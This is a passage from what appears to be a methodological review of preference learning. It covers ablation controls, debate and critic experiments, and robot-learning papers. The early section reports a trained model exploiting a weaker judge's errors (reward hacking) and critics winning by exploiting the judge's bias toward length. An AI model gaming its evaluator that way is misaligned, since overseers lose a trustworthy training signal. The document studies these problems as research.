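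When models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both judges knew most of the answers beforehand, perhaps from pretraining, so they were poor stand-ins for a supervisor who lacks that knowledge.

None of the models in these debate experiments had been trained on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward for training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, it also saw a critique, and the critic earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used true answers only to measure the results and to train a third model for comparison.

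| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only about 2 points. That gain understates the benefit. Under the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, it stayed near its peak for much longer. Developers without true labels wouldn't know when to stop training, and debate made the stopping point matter less.

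In early runs of the method, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Developers could notice such a one-sided contest without true labels, but they might miss a subtler weakness in the judge. The limit could also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error.

This experiment removed the hidden text, the quotation tool and the need to pick a stopping point together, so it supports the strategy of closing gaps. The model had still learned from human writing, and the problems were still solvable by people. Researchers could next remove human solutions from pretraining, or use a model that has learned to deceive. But they will always need known answers to measure accuracy, so the final step to tasks that nobody can judge has to rest on both the method's scores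 and an explanation of why it works.

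## What the cases share, where they differ, and which controls separate the causes

The researchers in the nine cases mostly disclosed what else their systems had learned from, including demonstrations, scripts, dense rewards and stronger models, but outsiders had to infer that Qwen had memorized test questions. Fewer papers included a run that showed how much this help improved the results, and other teams did some of the most revealing runs.

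| Case | Auxiliary supervision | Disclosed? | Control that exposed it | What remained for preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Episode endings, and engineers' rewards inside synthetic labels | Yes | Constant reward without demonstrations | Most of the skill in fixed-length episodes, and new behaviours such as backflips |
| Atari games | Demonstrations and an imitation term | Yes | Each ingredient alone, and phasing out imitation | Nearly everything in Pong and Enduro, but no progress without demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge |
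| Offline datasets | Recordings of competent behaviour | Data public, effect measured later | Zero, constant or random reward | Little on many running tasks, much in mazes |
| Minecraft | Scripts, labelled images and demonstrations | Yes | Scripted agent without learned navigation | Nothing in the winning agents |
| InstructGPT, WebGPT and book summaries | Demonstrations, a text browser and a fixed way of dividing books | Yes | Imitation baselines, and equal numbers of labels | A clear gain over imitation |
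| AI feedback | A critic stronger than the teacher | Yes | Imitation of the critic's own answers | Little in the original pipelines, more in some later ones |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Good chosen answers and imitation terms | Yes | Imitation of the chosen answers, and pairs of weak answers | A real gain from contrast, of disputed size |
| Random rewards | Pretraining, apparently including test questions | No | Random rewards and new questions | Not tested, since the rewards marked correct answers |
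| Weak supervisors and debate | Pretraining, true labels for tuning, and quotations from a hidden text | Yes | Students that had never seen the task, and debates with nothing hidden | A partial gain from weak labels and a modest one from debate |

### What the extra help did

On many of the D4RL running tasks, the recordings already showed a competent robot, so the preference labels could add little. Similarly, student models trained on GPT-4's answers had little left to learn from its preferences. When auxiliary supervision replaces preferences in this way, the system would do about as well with meaningless labels, so its score is not evidence for preference learning.

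In Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations and preferences seemed to depend on each other, because the demonstrations took the agent to places worth judging. PEBBLE's exploration phase and the first demonstrations in the book project also made comparisons more useful. Preferences deserve credit in these systems, provided something else supplies a good start. The source of that start matters because researchers can add an exploration bonus to almost any task, but can only get demonstrations of tasks someone can already do.

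The labels themselves can also contain extra help for the agent. A program that computes its choices from a dense reward passes on an engineer's idea of progress, and the automatic labels in Private Eye passed on the expert's play. Shuffling these labels would remove the engineer's or expert's knowledge along with the comparisons, so a lower score wouldn't show where the knowledge came from. To find out, researchers have to change who or what makes the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues did this when they had people teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward existed.

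### Seven controls

Each control in the table can rule out one explanation that competes with the preferences.

| Control | Result that favours preferences | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary supervision alone | It scores well below the full system | The extra help did all the work |
| Preferences alone | They score about as well as the full system | The system needed the extra help |
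| Uninformative reward | The score falls | Practice, data or the algorithm was enough |
| Shuffled labels | The score falls | Extra training on the same pairs was enough |
| Matched teacher and critic | The gain survives | The gain came from access to a stronger model |
| Matched human time and computing power | The gain survives | The gain came from spending more |
| Phasing out the extra help | The score holds or rises | The agent still depended on the help |

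Testing auxiliary supervision alone can easily produce an unfair comparison. In the Atari experiments, for example, the imitation-only agents did not practise in the game as the combined agents did. Training with an uninformative reward avoids this problem because the agent still practises. But the reward has to suit the setting, since a constant positive reward teaches the agent to survive if episodes can end early, and even random rewards changed Qwen's behaviour under one training algorithm. Using two kinds of uninformative reward is therefore safer than using one.

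When an agent trained on preferences alone fails, the result is also hard to interpret. The agent may have explored too little to give the judge useful clips, or the algorithm may have been a poor choice. In Q*bert, training on preferences alone produced scores more than twice as high with an older algorithm.

Researchers who match budgets must choose whether to match human time or computing power, because the better method can depend on which they match. WebGPT's best-of-64 selection made good use of the contractors' hours but needed 64 attempts at every question. Such a method can suit a team that is short of labellers better than one that is short of processors.

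### Removing a part and adding it

Most ablations remove one part from the full system. Researchers could also add one part to a bare system, and they would often get a different result.

Suppose a robot arm has an exploration bonus and a demonstration, and either is enough for it to reach a button. Removing only the bonus changes nothing, and neither does removing only the demonstration, so these two ablations would make both look useless. Adding either one to an agent that has neither would make the one added look essential.

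Parts that depend on each other produce the opposite pattern. In Montezuma's Revenge, removing the preferences and the practice that came with them eliminated most of the agent's score, but adding preferences to an agent without demonstrations did not improve its score. The two methods give the same result only when the parts work independently, as imitation and DPO nearly did when Pang and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics.

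Tuning can exaggerate the effect of removing a component. Researchers usually choose settings that suit the full system, which puts the reduced version at a disadvantage if it uses the same settings. WebGPT avoided this by tuning its imitation baseline too.

To support a claim that preferences will work where nobody can supply demonstrations, researchers therefore have to test them without demonstrations. Removing the preferences is not a sufficient test.

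### Six papers checked against the list

Robot papers are a good test of current practice because they often combine several kinds of help.

*Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated kitchen robot on 601 expert recordings mixed with 601 random ones. A program standing in for a person labelled 120 of the recordings as structured or noisy, and the robot learned reusable skills mainly from those that looked structured. The program then compared attempts at each task by how much closer each came to the finished state.

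Without the 120 labels, the robot solved none of the six tasks. With them, it eventually matched an agent that had clean expert recordings and the true reward on five tasks. The labels helped because they identified which half of the data to copy. Each label judged a single recording, so the labels don't count as preference feedback in the strict sense. Replacing the comparisons with a learned reward for finished subtasks made results worse on five of the six tasks. No run combined the learned skills with an uninformative reward, so it is unclear how often expert skills would complete a task by chance.

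*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful control of the group. It trained two-level agents, in which the higher level sets subgoals and the lower level tries to reach them. The agents had a curiosity bonus, a limit on how distant a subgoal could be, and a technique that treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended up. A program made most of the comparisons by measuring the distance to the goal. In a four-room maze, its formula gave each room a separate waypoint, so the labels also described the route.

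With no labels, the agent needed 3,522 episodes on average to succeed every time. About 180 labels cut this to 1,820 episodes, and roughly 2,800 labels cut it to 1,406. The other components could therefore solve the task alone. The labels made learning about twice as fast, with most of the benefit coming from the first 180. Zhou and colleagues also tested labels from people, but with only one training run per task.

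Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use a similar two-level agent in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*. The "primitive" in the title is the lower level, which learns its behaviour, unlike the hand-written skills in Minecraft. For each task, they collected about 10,000 comparisons from a program that counted how often each attempt reached the final goal. Two attempts that never reach it get the same score, so the comparisons contain little information until the agent sometimes succeeds.

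On the three harder tasks, the lower level also had one human demonstration and an imitation term. Singh and colleagues gave all the rival methods the same help, which makes the ranking fairer, but no run on those tasks shows what preferences do without a demonstration. Only the runs on the maze, the easiest task, tested that, and three rival methods did better there. In the appendix, Singh and colleagues suggest combining preferences with demonstrations in future research, although the agents already had both on three of the four tasks.

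*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o also wrote programs that produced 200 example attempts, some of them successful. During training, it edited single steps of preferred attempts to make them worse, and an extra loss term taught the reward model to focus on those steps.

The PRIMT paper removed each of five components on two of its eight tasks. Without the 200 examples, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final score. PRIMT is built on PEBBLE, though, so PEBBLE's own exploration phase may have made up for the missing examples. Removing the edited attempts or the extra loss term lowered performance much more.

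On two other tasks, PRIMT beat a version of PEBBLE that learned from error-free labels computed from the true reward. PRIMT's labels could not have matched that reward more closely, so the most likely cause is the examples and the edits. But the reward was written by engineers and only approximates success. GPT-4o's judgements may have been a better guide on those tasks, as human judgements were for the four-legged Ant. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report no results for an agent that learned from the 200 examples without any preferences.

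Two papers from 2026 separate the ingredients more directly. *VL-DPO* (2026) fine-tuned a driving model with imitation alone, with preferences from a vision-language model alone, and with both. Together with the original model, these runs cover all four combinations. Imitation alone improved a score based on human preferences more than preferences alone did, and preferences alone made the planned paths less accurate. The combination worked best. But the imitation run trained on the paths that people had rated highest, so it also relied on human preferences.

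*VL-DPO* also reports that the model's preferences worked better than human ones when combined with imitation. The paper attributes this to the model's more diverse and informative signals. But the model also provided more comparisons, up to 11 per driving scene against 3 from people, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's individual judgements were better.

The other paper, *OHP-RL*, combines human guidance with a reward from the environment. On a task where a robot has to press a bell, the guidance alone produced a success rate of 34%. Two other variants in the ablation change the weight of the guidance, but no variant removes it.

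| Paper | Was there a run without preferences? | Was there a run with preferences but without the main extra help? |
|---|---|---|
| *Skill Preferences* | Partly: no labels while learning skills | No |
| *MENTOR* | Yes | Roughly: plain PEBBLE, which rarely learned |
| Singh and colleagues | Partly: the environment's reward replaced them | Only in the maze |
| *PRIMT* | Partly: the environment's reward replaced them | Roughly: PEBBLE with error-free labels |
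| *VL-DPO* | Yes, with examples that people had rated highest | Yes |
| *OHP-RL* | Not in this ablation | Yes |

None of the four papers from 2021 to 2025 reports a control with shuffled labels or an uninformative reward. These controls are less well known than removing a component, but they would have been easy to add.

### What reviewers ask for

The problem is much wider than preference learning. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers often propose many changes at once without showing which one produced the improvement. They suspected that reviewers encourage this by rewarding technical novelty. In one of their examples, researchers had credited a series of improvements to complicated new network designs, but when a later team tuned all the networks equally well, a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

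Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablations but call them "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. Studying errors and changing the dataset can be just as informative. The work on random rewards supports this, since researchers learned a lot by counting how often Qwen wrote Python and by testing it on new questions.

Reviewers now routinely ask for ablations. For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected about 89,100 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2023 and 2025. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablations. In a sample of 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested new ablations, the authors accepted the suggestions in 41 cases.

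These requests may not lead to the experiments that preference learning needs. Abramovich and Chechik also examined 230 ablations in published papers and found that 41% removed a component and 59% modified one. Both kinds start from the full system, so a paper can contain many ablations and still not show what its preferences achieve without the other help. Official checklists don't require authors to show this either. The NeurIPS checklist, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues completed for PRIMT, has 16 questions on matters such as reproducibility, error bars and computing resources, but none on which component produced a gain.

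### Does only the whole system matter?

For a product, an engineer could rightly object that separating the causes doesn't matter, because the system only has to work as a whole. If a company's kitchen robot loads the dishwasher reliably, its customers have no reason to care whether it learned from demonstrations or comparisons. The company only needs to know whether it could leave out an expensive part of the training.

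The objection fails when someone claims that the method will work elsewhere. Suppose a team reads that a preference method matches the true reward on Hopper, and then applies it to recordings of random journeys through a maze. An agent could have learned the task from the Hopper recordings under almost any reward, so the score is no evidence that a learned reward can guide an agent through the maze. A developer who tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math, which improved even with random rewards, could be misled in the same way.

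A more practical objection is that careful experiments slow research down. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that this sometimes justifies publishing without them. A paper on image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of the techniques later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting might not have been worth it. They also consider whether some researchers could build systems while others work out why they succeed.

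This division of labour has worked fairly well for preference learning. Shin and colleagues tested datasets made by others, and Sharma and colleagues analysed other developers' pipelines. But it depends on the builders releasing enough material for others to repeat the tests.

### Cheaper designs

Testing every combination of seven components takes 128 conditions, or 640 training runs if researchers repeat each one five times. Statisticians use fractional designs to run only a carefully chosen subset. Eight conditions are enough to estimate each component's separate effect, but only if the components don't interact. With 16 conditions, interactions between pairs no longer distort the separate effects, but researchers can't distinguish all of those interactions from one another. These designs are risky here because researchers often need to know about the interactions most.

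Another way to use 16 conditions is to run the full system, the bare system, seven versions with one part removed from the full system, and seven with one part added to the bare system. If a component matters in one of these comparisons but not the other, its effect must depend on other components. This doesn't identify which ones, but it shows which component's interactions to test.

If researchers only want to know how much the preferences contributed, they can treat all the other help as a single component. That leaves four conditions, or 20 runs with five repeats of each. They can start by comparing the full system with a copy that has shuffled labels. If the two score about the same, the preferences are not responsible for the gain, and there is little reason to run the other conditions. If the scores differ, dividing the other help into parts becomes worthwhile.

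These extra runs would be affordable for many robot studies. PRIMT cost about $80 to $124 per task in GPT-4o fees, and training took around seven hours. An agent that only copied the 200 examples would have needed no new labels. Lipton and Steinhardt estimate that meeting their standards often takes just a few more days of experiments.

Large language models are harder to test because even one extra training run can be very expensive. Developers can test all the combinations on a small model and repeat only the most informative ones at full size. The repeats are essential because a result can depend on the model as well as the method. For example, feedback from GPT-4 helped Llama 7B much less than it helped other models.
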